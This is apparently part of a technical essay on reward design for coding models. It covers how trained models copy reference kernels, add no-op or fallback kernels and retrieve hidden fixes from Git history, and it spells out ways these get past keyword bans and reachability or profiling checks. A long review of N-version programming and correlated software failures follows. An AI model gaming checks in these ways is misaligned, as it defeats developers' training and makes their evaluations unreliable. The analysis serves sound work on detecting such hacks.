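Removing the correctness bonus would not remove the incentive to copy the reference, because a copy would still earn 1 from its speedup. When Baronio and colleagues removed the bonus, the training reward stopped rising. When they raised the bonus to 1, the reward also levelled off, and later fell, because the model concentrated on correctness and explored fewer ways to gain speed.

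As with tampering, GRPO reinforces copying most strongly on tasks that the model cannot yet solve. Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per task in their single-attempt training. If 15 fail and the other is a copy, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.87, however small its reward. Baronio and colleagues similarly explain that their smaller model copied because hacked kernels were probably the only ones that earned any reward on tasks it could not solve. They responded by switching to the more capable QwQ-32B.

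A designer could instead pay only for speedups of at least 1.2, which would normally leave a copy with nothing, but fewer honest attempts would earn a reward. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained produced a correct kernel at least as fast as the reference in 8.8% of attempts at KernelBench's Level 2 tasks, which combine several operators. Only 5.6% of attempts reached a speedup of 1.2.

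### Searching the source text

Baronio and colleagues gave no reward to code that contained torch.nn or torch.nn.functional, the parts of PyTorch that hold most neural-network operators. They also banned "try" and "except", which the fallback used, and "pass", which the inheriting class used to mark an empty block.

A ban on particular words is easy to get around. A solution can call torch.relu, which computes the same function as the banned torch.nn.ReLU, and a class that inherits from the reference can have a docstring as its body instead of the banned "pass".

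Taken literally, the ban would also reject honest solutions. One of the successful kernels in the *Kevin* paper uses torch.nn.Module and torch.nn.Parameter, which organise the program and store its numbers but do none of the computation being optimised. Even the example solution in the model's prompt imports torch.nn. The check Baronio and colleagues ran was therefore presumably narrower than they described. A plain text search would also match "pass" in a comment about a two-pass sum and "try" in the word "entry". Parsing the code avoids these two errors because a parser can tell Python keywords from other text.

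### Following the code and watching it run

Tehrani and colleagues examine the solution's code without running it, using what they call static reachability analysis. Their program parses the solution and starts from the class that the harness will call. It follows each name in that class to the function or class it refers to, then does the same for the names it finds there. If it never reaches a kernel, the reward is 0.

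Liu and colleagues record which Triton kernels start while the solution runs. They test it in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes because one hacked solution skipped the real computation in training mode. A solution that runs no Triton kernel in either mode counts as incorrect.

The following comparison is based on how the two checks work and does not show measured detection rates:

| Solution | Reachability analysis | Record of kernels that ran |
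|---|---|---|
| Copy with no new kernel | Catches it | Catches it |
| New kernel that nothing calls | Catches it | Catches it |
| New kernel behind a condition that is never met | Misses it | Catches it |
| Fallback to PyTorch when the new kernel fails | Misses it | Catches it if no kernel started |
| New kernel whose result the program ignores | Misses it | Misses it |
| Identity or no-op kernel added to a copy | Misses it | Misses it |

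Reachability analysis misses the hidden and failing kernels because it follows names without working out which lines will run. It can also reject a legitimate solution that picks its kernel from a table defined outside any function or class, because it may never find the kernel. The run-time record avoids that error, but it would reject a solution that gains speed by removing a redundant step and needs no new kernel.

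Neither check tests whether the new kernel contributes to the answer. For that, Tehrani and colleagues use a second copy of GPT-5 to check every solution that passes the reachability analysis for the six known hacks or an unfamiliar one. They report no error rates for this judge. A harness could also deliberately corrupt the new kernel's output and test whether the final answer changes. This would expose a kernel whose output the program ignores, but an identity kernel would go undetected because the answer passes through it.

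Of the three groups, only Liu and colleagues report how often hacking occurred during training. With their check in place, the share of hacked solutions from their larger model fell from about 20% to about 3% on Level 2. On the single-operator tasks it was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. Without the check, performance stopped improving after about 50 training steps. The check clearly made training more effective, but the final percentages may be too low, because if they come from the same check, they leave out every copy that also runs a trivial kernel.

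### Solutions that copy most of the reference

A solution can also copy only part of the reference. Liu and colleagues describe one that replaced a small summation with a new kernel, which accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time, and left everything else to PyTorch. They call this lazy optimization. AutoTriton's results suggest that it is common, since 30.6% of its Level 2 solutions were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2% reached a speedup of 1.2. When such a solution matches the reference, that is evidence only about the small part the model wrote.

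A solution can use a PyTorch operator without avoiding work. In a better solution from the same project, new kernels took up 86.15% of the GPU time, but PyTorch still performed a convolution, a common operation in image processing. PyTorch uses a highly tuned Nvidia library for this, which the model could not match in Triton. Baronio and colleagues treated leaving a convolution to PyTorch as reward hacking and gave such solutions 0. A human engineer might well leave the convolution to PyTorch too, so such a ban can penalise good engineering.

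Liu and colleagues instead added a profiling reward, equal to the share of GPU time spent in the new kernels. To see its effect, suppose the reference takes time *T* and a solution copies it, then adds a useless kernel that takes time *t*. If GPU work accounts for all the running time, the reward is

1 + *T*/(*T* + *t*) + *t*/(*T* + *t*) = 2

The useless kernel lowers the speedup by as much as it raises the profiling reward. A kernel that does all the work itself at half the reference's speed now earns 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Without the profiling reward, it would earn 1.5, less than the 2 earned by a plain copy. The profiling reward therefore makes a slow kernel that does all the work worth more than a copy. But a failed attempt still earns 0, so a model that cannot write a correct kernel still earns more by submitting a padded copy.

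They also filter training examples by profiling share, discarding those below 0.3 and keeping those at 0.4 or above. Between the two thresholds, the chance of keeping an example rises steadily. This removes copies of the reference with a tiny added kernel, but a copy whose useless kernel takes as long as the reference has a share of 0.5 and would pass the filter.

### Finding the reference in a repository

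An agent working on an ordinary software project may be able to find a finished solution that the task's designers meant to hide. Many training tasks restore a project to an earlier state and ask the agent to write a change that the project's programmers later made. The programmers' version is the reference solution. Most of these tasks base the reward on hidden tests rather than a direct comparison of outputs, but an agent that copies the reference solution will still pass because its code behaves the same way.

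*Maco-RL* reports that some agents retrieved fixes from the project's Git history, which stores past versions of the code. Others found the target code in build folders, packaged copies of the software and installation caches. In one early training run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at a set of tasks that involve adding features, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. These figures imply that an attempt that used retrieved code was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not. Some of that difference may reflect which tasks had leaks. In the Qwen team's records, by contrast, attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average.

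The developers removed the leaks they had identified. Such a clean-up is possible because the agent can do the task without the finished code, unlike a model that has to speed up a supplied program. It must be thorough, because resetting a Git project to an earlier version leaves the later versions in its storage. An installed copy of the software may also contain the finished feature, even if the history does not. Agents are likely to find whatever remains. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) reports that nearly every model tested still tried to recover the answer after a clean-up had removed it.

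## What agreement between two fallible programs proves

Even when the harness protects the reference and the solution does not copy it, both programs can be wrong. Their agreement proves less the more often they give the same wrong output.

### The chance of error after a match

Take one randomly chosen input that has exactly one right output, and let

- *p* be the probability that the solution is wrong on it,
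- *q* be the probability that the reference is wrong on it,
- *b* be the probability that both are wrong, and
- *s* be the share of these joint errors in which the two wrong outputs are identical.

The outputs match if both programs are right or if both give the same wrong answer. The probability that both are right is 1 − *p* − *q* + *b*, where the last term corrects for counting joint errors twice. The probability of an identical wrong output is *sb*. So the chance that the solution is wrong, given a match, is

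P(wrong | match) = *sb* / (1 − *p* − *q* + *b* + *sb*)

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the comparison detects every other error, meaning that the outputs differ whenever only one program is wrong or the two are wrong in different ways.

Suppose the solution is wrong with probability 0.2 and the reference with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.02. Suppose also that half of these joint errors are identical. Now suppose the programs have the same error rates but share more mistakes, so that both are wrong with probability 0.08 and 90% of the joint errors are identical.

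| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Only the solution wrong | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Only the reference wrong | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Both wrong, different outputs | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Both wrong, identical outputs | 0.01 | 0.072 |
| Outputs match | 0.73 | 0.852 |
| Chance of error after a match | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Both programs are no less accurate in the right-hand column, where they share errors, but a match is much weaker evidence that the solution is correct. The proportion of the solution's wrong answers that earn credit rises from 5% with independent errors to 36% with shared errors. The outputs also match more often when errors are shared, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the reference is good.

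If the outputs differ, the solution may be right and the reference wrong. *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, describes a way to use how reliable each program has been to work out which of several conflicting outputs is most likely to be correct. In the independent case above, the outputs differ with probability 0.27, which includes a probability of 0.08 that they differ and the solution is right. The solution is therefore right in about 30% of disagreements, and an agreement reward counts all of these correct outputs as failures.

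An accurate reference limits the harm from shared errors, because the two programs can't both be wrong more often than the reference is. In the worst case for this example, the solution repeats every reference error exactly, and the chance of error after a match is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. If the reference were as unreliable as the solution and they shared every error, the outputs would always match and the chance of error would stay at 20%, so the test would provide no information.

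### Why separately written programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why it is unsafe to assume that programs fail independently, even if their programmers work separately. Engineers often make this assumption about hardware components because each wears out on its own, but software faults are mistakes in design.

Their model treats developing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. The difficulty function *d*(*x*) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input *x*. For a language model in training, *d*(*x*) is the share of its attempts at the task that would fail on *x*.

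1. On a fixed input *x*, two programs drawn separately both fail with probability *d*(*x*) × *d*(*x*), so on that one input their failures are independent.
2. Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability E[*d*] and both fail with probability E[*d*²], where E stands for the average.
3. The variance of *d* is E[*d*²] − (E[*d*])², so

P(both fail) = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*)

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be only (E[*d*])². The variance of *d* adds to this, so joint failures are more common than independence predicts unless every input that occurs is equally difficult.

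Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. A tail on one coin makes the second condition more likely, which raises the chance of a tail on the other. In the same way, when one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

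The effect is much larger if programs fail on only a few inputs. Suppose *d* is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.0025%. But both programs actually fail together on 0.5² × 1%, or 0.25%, of inputs, which is 100 times as many. If one program fails on an input, the other has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

This effect remains even when different people write the two programs, because the model already assumes that they do. Eckhardt and Lee stress that "independent" describes how the programs are selected and does not mean that they fail independently. Two programmers who never communicate can both find flat triangles harder than other triangles.

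Low failure rates don't guarantee independence either. Eckhardt and Lee had little data on real programs, so they used illustrative figures. In one example, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is about 0.02%. These figures imply that two programs fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. Later experiments also found more joint failures than independence predicts. Ron and colleagues counted 429 inputs on which at least two agent-written programs failed, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

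The model describes the average over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair may never fail on the same input. An agreement reward usually has one fixed reference, so how often the solution and the reference fail together depends on how difficult the solution's author finds the inputs on which that reference fails. A reference that fails only on inputs that everyone else finds easy would share few errors with the solution.

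Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a cause called error masking. Suppose two programs should return "yes" if at least one of several conditions holds, but they have unrelated faults that sometimes make a false condition appear true. If another condition is true, "yes" is still the right answer and the fault has no visible effect. Both faults can therefore cause wrong answers only on inputs where the right answer is "no".

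Suppose 5% of inputs are of this kind, and each program errs on 10% of them independently. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and both fail on 0.05%, which is 20 times the product of their failure rates. Bishop calls this ratio the dependency factor. It equals 1 divided by the share of inputs on which the faults can show, regardless of the error rates on those inputs.

### Using two different methods

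Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, summarise the result. Each method has its own difficulty function, *d*_A or *d*_B, and two programs, one from each method, both fail with probability

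E[*d*_A *d*_B] = E[*d*_A] × E[*d*_B] + Cov(*d*_A, *d*_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

In the circle task, for example, suppose one method always leads to the circumcircle error. The other leads to a program that finds the greatest distance between any two of the points and returns "yes" if this is at most twice the radius. For the points (0,0), (6,0) and (3,4) and radius 3, the greatest distance is 6, so the program returns "yes". The right answer is "no", because the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 3.125.

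The distance program can fail only on triangles whose angles are all below 90 degrees, and the circumcircle program only on those with an angle above 90 degrees. They are never both wrong on the same triangle, so the covariance is negative. Both programs are faulty, but whenever their answers match, the answer is right. Bishop reports a similar pair of faults in programs for protecting a nuclear reactor. One fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other always a wrong 0, so they never caused failures on the same input.

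Most differences in method are likely to be less complete. Suppose programs from method A fail half the time on one group of inputs and 10% of the time on another, while programs from method B do the reverse. Each group contains 1% of all inputs, and the programs never fail elsewhere. Programs from either method then fail on 0.6% of inputs on average. Two programs from the same method both fail on 0.26% of inputs, compared with 0.1% for two programs from different methods. Using both methods cuts joint failures by more than half, but they are still about 28 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

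Popov and Littlewood think the covariance is unlikely to be negative in practice. Even so, if two programs from one method fail together as often as two from the other, a mixed pair will fail together no more often on average. But if one method is much more reliable, two programs from that method may fail together less often than a mixed pair. Using a different method for the reference therefore doesn't help if the resulting reference has too many errors.

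### Coincident failures and identical wrong outputs

A coincident failure is an input on which both programs are wrong, whether or not their outputs are the same. Eckhardt and Lee counted all such failures because they were studying N-version programming, in which several programs run together and the majority decides the output. They had in mind critical uses such as flight control, where lacking a correct majority can be disastrous even if the wrong outputs differ.

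An agreement reward wrongly gives credit only when both programs produce the same wrong output. If their wrong outputs differ, the solution loses credit, as it should. Eckhardt and Lee's formula therefore gives an upper limit on how often a shared error earns a reward, and the actual rate is lower if wrong answers vary.

How much they can vary depends on the number of possible outputs. McAllister, Tai and Vouk (1987), in *Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability*, include a model in which errors are independent and all wrong outputs are equally likely. If an input has *r* possible outputs, *r* − 1 of them are wrong, so two wrong programs match with probability 1/(*r* − 1). For the solution and reference with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, this gives:

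| Possible outputs | Joint errors that are identical | Chance of error after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.4% |
| 11 | 10% | 0.28% |
| 101 | 1% | 0.03% |

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two programs that are both wrong always match. Asking for a more detailed output can expose some of these errors. Take the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) with radius 5, for which the right answer is "yes". A circumcircle program answers "no" because it calculates a radius of 13. A program that mistakenly centres its circle on the average of the three points also answers "no", because it calculates a radius of about 5.01. Their outputs would differ if the task asked for the radius.

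The programs that Ron and colleagues tested also make a yes/no decision, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The test compared 241 yes/no values for each input, including intermediate results, so wrong programs had more chances to differ. Comparing intermediate results can also reveal faults that are masked in the final answer.

A large number of possible outputs helps less if programmers tend to make the same mistake. McAllister and colleagues describe equally likely wrong outputs as the best case. If an input has a thousand possible wrong outputs but 80% of failing programs return the same one, two failing programs match at least 64% of the time.

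Numerical tolerance can also hide an error that only one program makes. In an example adapted from Kim and colleagues, the right answer is 3.5 and anything within 0.1 of it is acceptable. The reference returns 3.4, which is acceptable, and the solution returns 3.3, which is not. If the comparison tolerates differences slightly larger than 0.1, it accepts the solution's wrong answer. The formula for the chance of error after a match omits such cases because it assumes the comparison detects every error that only one program makes.

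### Testing more inputs

Let δ be the share of inputs on which the two programs give different outputs. The probability that *n* randomly chosen inputs reveal at least one difference is

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

When two programs have exactly the same error, like the two circumcircle programs earlier, δ is 0, so testing more inputs or searching for difficult ones cannot reveal the error.

The earlier example with shared errors also applies to whole programs. Suppose the solution has a 20% chance of containing an error, the reference has a 10% chance, and there is an 8% chance that both do. Suppose also that when both contain errors, their outputs are the same on every input 90% of the time. If the tests reveal every difference between the programs, a solution that matches the reference on every test still has an 8.5% chance of being wrong. With fewer tests, the chance is higher because unshared errors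 can also go unnoticed.

More inputs do help if the programs share only part of an error. Susan Brilliant and John Knight examine this case in an appendix to *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), where they call the method comparison testing. They had at first concluded that it would be dangerous for critical software, because separately written programs so often failed together. When they studied the individual faults, they found that very few pairs behaved identically. More often, two faults gave the same wrong output on some inputs but caused separate failures on others.

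Suppose a fault makes the solution fail on 1% of inputs. With a perfect reference, 299 random tests give a 95% chance of detecting it. If the reference gives the same wrong output on 90% of the failing inputs and is right everywhere else, the two programs differ on only 0.1% of all inputs, and a 95% chance of detection takes about 2,995 tests.

Comparison testing may still find more faults than checking answers by hand, because it can run far more tests. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a person who checks 100 outputs has about a 9.5% chance of finding it. With 10,000 automatic comparisons, the chance is about 63%, even if the reference program gives the same wrong output on 90% of the affected inputs. If it does so on all of them, the chance is zero. *On the performance of software testing using multiple versions* (Brilliant, Knight and Ammann, 1990) returns to this method.

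### Adding more reference programs

A harness could use several references and accept the answer that most of them give. In the model by McAllister and colleagues, the chance that an answer is correct rises toward 100% as more programs agree on it, provided that each program is right more often than a random guess among the *r* possible outputs would be. For a yes/no question, that means more than half the time.

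That result assumes that every program is equally reliable on every input and that failures are independent. On a difficult input, an answer can be less likely to be right when more programs agree on it. Suppose 60% of possible programs get a particular yes/no question wrong. If two programs agree, their answer is right 31% of the time, compared with 23% for three programs and 12% for five.

A majority vote has the same problem. Each program is wrong on this input with probability 0.6, but a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.648, and a majority of five with probability 0.683. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if most programs fail on some inputs, adding programs can eventually make the system less reliable. In one of their examples, seven programs worked best.

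If no input makes half the programs fail, adding programs to a majority vote always lowers its average failure rate, but often by much less than if the programs failed independently. In one example, where the programs' average failure rate is 0.02%, five programs would be enough to bring the rate of majority failure below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed under a model that accounts for some inputs being harder than others.

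### Repairing programs after a difference

Back-to-back testing is differential testing of separately written programs in which the team fixes whichever program is wrong each time their outputs differ. McAllister and colleagues summarise an experiment by Vouk and others that used this method early in testing. The method considerably increased the chance of detecting failures when the correlation between the programs' failures was small enough, and in some cases it helped even when the correlation was fairly high.

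Popov and Littlewood work out the best and worst outcomes. In the best case, when both programs fail on an input, their wrong outputs always differ, so the comparison detects every failure, as a perfect test oracle would. In the worst case, their wrong outputs are always identical, so the comparison detects only the failures on inputs where one program fails alone.

To see the effect of the worst case, suppose only the solution is wrong on 12% of inputs, only the reference on 2%, and both on 8%. The team finds and correctly repairs every failure that affects one program alone:

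| | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Solution wrong | 20% | 8% |
| Reference wrong | 10% | 8% |
| Both wrong with the same output | 8% | 8% |
| Outputs match | 86% | 100% |

Both programs have improved, but their joint failure rate has not changed. They now agree on every input, so further comparison can't find the remaining errors. Popov and Littlewood conclude that in this case back-to-back testing does not make the combined system any more reliable, because the programs become less diverse as they improve.

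Their conclusion holds if each repair affects only inputs on which one program failed alone. But if a fault is partly shared, the team may discover it on an input where the programs differ, and correcting the underlying mistake may also fix the inputs on which both failed. This is a realistic possibility because Brilliant and Knight found that most overlaps are partial.

Nobody corrects the reference's errors under an agreement reward, so a solution trained until it matched the reference everywhere would copy them all. In the example above, it would be wrong on 10% of inputs, including the 2% where only the reference was originally wrong.

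Testing can make programs more alike even if nobody compares their outputs. Popov and Littlewood show that two programs drawn separately from the same population, and then debugged on the same set of tests, are on average more likely to fail together than if each had its own set. Suppose every program starts with a fault on a certain input, and a randomly generated set of tests has a 50% chance of exposing it. With separate sets, both programs keep the fault 25% of the time. With one shared set, both keep it 50% of the time, because the tests expose it in both programs or in neither. A reference and a solution debugged on the same visible tests can be alike for this reason, even if their authors worked separately.

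Running both programs on the same tests can sometimes make the combined system more reliable than testing each on its own set. If tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, Popov and Littlewood suggest combining the two sets and running both programs on all the tests. This makes the programs more alike, but it also removes more faults from each.

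## The N-version experiments with human programmers

Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) described N-version programming in conference papers in 1977 and 1978. They hoped that several separately written programs, with a vote on each output, would be more reliable than any one of them. Avizienis later suggested that developers could also save money, because each program would need less testing. He based this on what he called a "fundamental conjecture" that two programs written separately will rarely produce similar errors at the same point.

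The size of the benefit depends on whether the programs fail independently. If three programs each fail independently on a share *p* of inputs, at least two fail together on a share 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Three programs that each fail once in 55,000 runs would then lose their correct majority about once in a billion runs. That is roughly the failure rate aviation regulators expect of critical systems, and nobody can confirm a rate that low by testing one program directly.

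The early evidence was limited. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that Chen took four of 16 programs, added three that the researchers had written, and ran them on 32 inputs. Groups of three failed on 10% of these inputs. In a later UCLA study with 18 programs and 100 inputs, single programs failed 27% of the time and groups of three failed 20% of the time. Neither study tested whether the failures were independent.

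### The 1986 experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson designed an experiment to test independence directly. They first reported it in a 1985 technical report, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and followed it with a journal paper in 1986. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program, called the Launch Interceptor Program, decides from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. The circle task is a simplified version of one of its conditions.

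The specification was only six pages long because Knight and Leveson had removed everything about algorithms, to leave room for different designs. The finished programs ranged from 310 to 781 lines. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The students tested their own programs.
2. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several programs shared.
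3. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs, which followed a pattern of use that engineers at Boeing considered realistic.
4. They compared all 241 yes/no values in each output with those of a reference program, which they called the gold program.

The gold program came from an earlier experiment on the same problem. According to the 1986 paper, it had already run on several million test cases. This makes a gross error unlikely, but a mistake that the gold program shared with all 27 students' programs would not have shown up. Such mistakes occur even in carefully checked references. Bishop describes a nuclear reactor protection project whose supposedly perfect programs shared a fault because the acceptance test was wrong.

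The students' programs were good. Six never failed in a million runs, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and the worst was 0.009. But the 1986 paper counts 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To see how many to expect under independence, let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate of program *i*. The probability *P*₀ that no program fails is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). The probability *P*₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all 27 programs, of the chance that this program fails and the other 26 do not. The rest, *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, is the probability that at least two fail. With *N* inputs and *K* observed joint failures, the test statistic is

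*z* = (*K* − *NP*) / √(*NP*(1 − *P*))

Here *N* is one million and *K* is 1,255. The paper gives *z* as 100.51, which implies that about 126 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. A *z* above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

### What the result rejects

Knight and Leveson drew one conclusion from this: for this problem, the programs did not fail independently, so reliability estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic. They did not claim that the same would hold for every problem, or that using several programs brings no benefit. Their own data show a considerable benefit:

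| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 700 |
| Majority of three, as observed | 40 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | at most 1.5 |

The last figure is 3 × 0.0007², which is an upper limit because the programs had unequal failure rates. Voting among three programs therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, whereas independent failures would have given a factor of more than 450. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, argues that using several versions improves reliability, but by far too little to compete on cost with other kinds of fault tolerance.

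The 1,255 joint failures include inputs on which the programs gave different wrong outputs, so the count is only an upper limit on how often an agreement reward would accept matching wrong outputs.

### Which faults coincided

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to faults in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Bishop counts eight such faults, the most widespread of which appeared in four of the 27 programs. The coincident failures always involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or a conversation between students cannot explain them.

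In other cases the errors looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the program. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they looked at what each program computed for the inputs on which it failed. Some inputs are hard to handle in several parts of a solution, so different mistakes cause failures on the same inputs. For example, two different errors can each lead a program to reject a flat triangle.

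Paul Ammann and John Knight examined the shape of these difficult areas in another part of Knight's 1987 report. They held most inputs fixed, varied two coordinates of the radar points, and marked where a faulty program gave a wrong answer. At the resolution they used, the failures formed patches with no correct answers inside. The patches differed enormously in size. Points 0.2 apart were enough to map one, but another needed points 0.000001 apart. Random inputs would hit the large patch often and the small one almost never, so a million agreements provide little evidence about faults that cause such small patches.

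The specification does not seem to have caused the coincident failures in this experiment. Knight and Leveson had it independently reviewed, and it drew on experience from the earlier project. In other experiments, the specification was a main source of shared faults. In a German reactor experiment that Bishop reviews, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but after acceptance testing they made up 10 of the remaining 18. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but left the ambiguities in the specification. In an experiment with 20 programs, McAllister and colleagues found seven faults that several programs shared. The only two that were hard to detect came from ambiguous specifications.

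Bishop also suggests that the Launch Interceptor results may overstate the problem, because the program combines many conditions with "or", so a correct condition often masks a faulty one. He estimates that masking alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as independence predicts, and the observed ratio was about ten. Masking cannot fully explain the results, though, because some programmers did make the same mistakes. Later experiments on flight software, where little masking was possible, also found dependent failures.

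### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming properly. Knight and Leveson published a reply after nearly five years of such criticism. The reply is one side of a heated dispute, but it quotes the objections at length.

The critics pointed out that the programmers were students doing a class project. Knight and Leveson agreed that professionals would have been better subjects, but the UCLA experiments had also used students. They also did not think it obvious that professionals would share fewer errors, since students' mistakes might well be more random. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, but their program failed on the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

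A second objection was about the development process. Avizienis and Lyu had run a stricter project at UCLA where six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. They found only one identical pair among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, and another pair among five faults testing uncovered later. They concluded that a disciplined process avoids the problem.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults but never measured how often programs failed together. Their own analysis had shown that different faults can make programs fail together, so a low count of identical faults does not establish that programs fail independently. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so many of the algorithms and intermediate results that the programs hardly differed in design.

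A NASA-sponsored project at four universities provided better evidence on this point. It produced 20 programs for an aircraft navigation instrument using a method close to the UCLA one, and Kelly was among its researchers. An analysis of about 921,000 test cases again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A more careful process may reduce joint failures, but it did not make the failures independent in this project.

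Joseph also considered the 200-case acceptance test far too small. Knight and Leveson explained that it was meant only to screen out programs unsuitable for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. They doubted that more testing would have helped much with shared faults. In Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. A test writer may overlook the same special case as the programmers.

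The objection that Knight and Leveson had studied a single small problem was largely correct, and they had said so in 1986. The UCLA program was also small by industrial standards, at 1,288 lines in its Pascal version. Ron and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with coding agents but used the same Launch Interceptor specification, so their work does not answer the objection either.

Joseph also argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when the joint errors are similar, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted dissimilar ones. They answered that a system also fails when it produces no majority.

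### Whether several programs are worth having

Les Hatton made the economic case for diversity in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997). He argued that three ordinary programs should be compared with a single program developed with the same total effort. On the 1986 figures, three programs cost about three times as much as one and fail about one-seventeenth as often. Hatton doubted that any known method could improve a single program that much for the same money. When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, they knew of only one experiment that had compared N-version programming with the alternatives.

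Bishop approaches the question through the chance of getting programs with no faults at all. If a randomly chosen program is fault-free with probability *p*, at least two of three are fault-free with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*):

| Experiment | Fault-free programs | Chance that one program is fault-free | Chance that at least two of three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 6 of 27 | 22% | 12.6% |
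| NASA | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Iowa and Rockwell flight control, after two acceptance tests | 11 of 12 | 92% | 98% |

By this measure, three programs are better than one only if more than half of all programs are fault-free. The measure is pessimistic because it assumes that two faulty programs always fail together. Bishop therefore also calculates the chance for Knight and Leveson's programs counting only the most widespread similar fault, and gets 94%. This figure is too optimistic because different faults can also cause joint failures. He concludes that diversity inspires most confidence when the individual programs are good, and that it cannot replace careful quality control.

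A pair of programs that acts only when both agree is safer than a majority vote of three. The pair is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, so with *p* = 0.9 it has a 99% chance of being safe, compared with 97% for three voting programs. Shutdown systems in nuclear plants often work this way, because stopping the reactor is a safe response to any disagreement. An agreement reward follows the same rule when it withholds credit because the two programs' outputs differ.

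Comparing separately written programs also helps find faults before anyone relies on the programs. Bishop reports that comparing the Launch Interceptor programs revealed 18 of 27 known faults, as many as more laborious methods found. In the reactor project, comparison revealed 31 of 33. Different procedures may explain part of the gap. The reactor team investigated all three programs after any difference, while the Launch Interceptor study counted a fault as found only if the majority was right. Such a rule misses cases in which two programs share an error and are in the majority against the correct one.

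*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) makes the most favourable claims. In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same navigation instrument as in the NASA project. After passing about 1,200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed, and no input caused more than two to fail. Cai and colleagues estimate that three programs are 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one.

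That estimate is too high because Cai and colleagues undercount the groups of three affected by each joint failure. They divide the 57 joint failures, each involving one pair of programs, by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But each pair belongs to 32 groups, one for every other program that could join it, so the average group fails on 57 × 32 / 5,984, or 0.30, of 100,000 inputs. A single program fails on 139, so the gain is about 460-fold. The same correction to their model-based range gives roughly 30 to 650. This is still a large gain, well above the 17-fold gain in the 1986 data.

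Cai and colleagues also put the gain in the NASA project at a factor of 80 to 330, but Bishop reports a factor of only 4, and the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply about 30. Much of the gap probably comes from the failure rate of a single program, which Cai and colleagues give as 0.069 and Knight and Leveson as 0.006. The lower rate fits better with the total of almost 100,000 failures that Cai and colleagues report, and using it would reduce their range to about 7 to 29.

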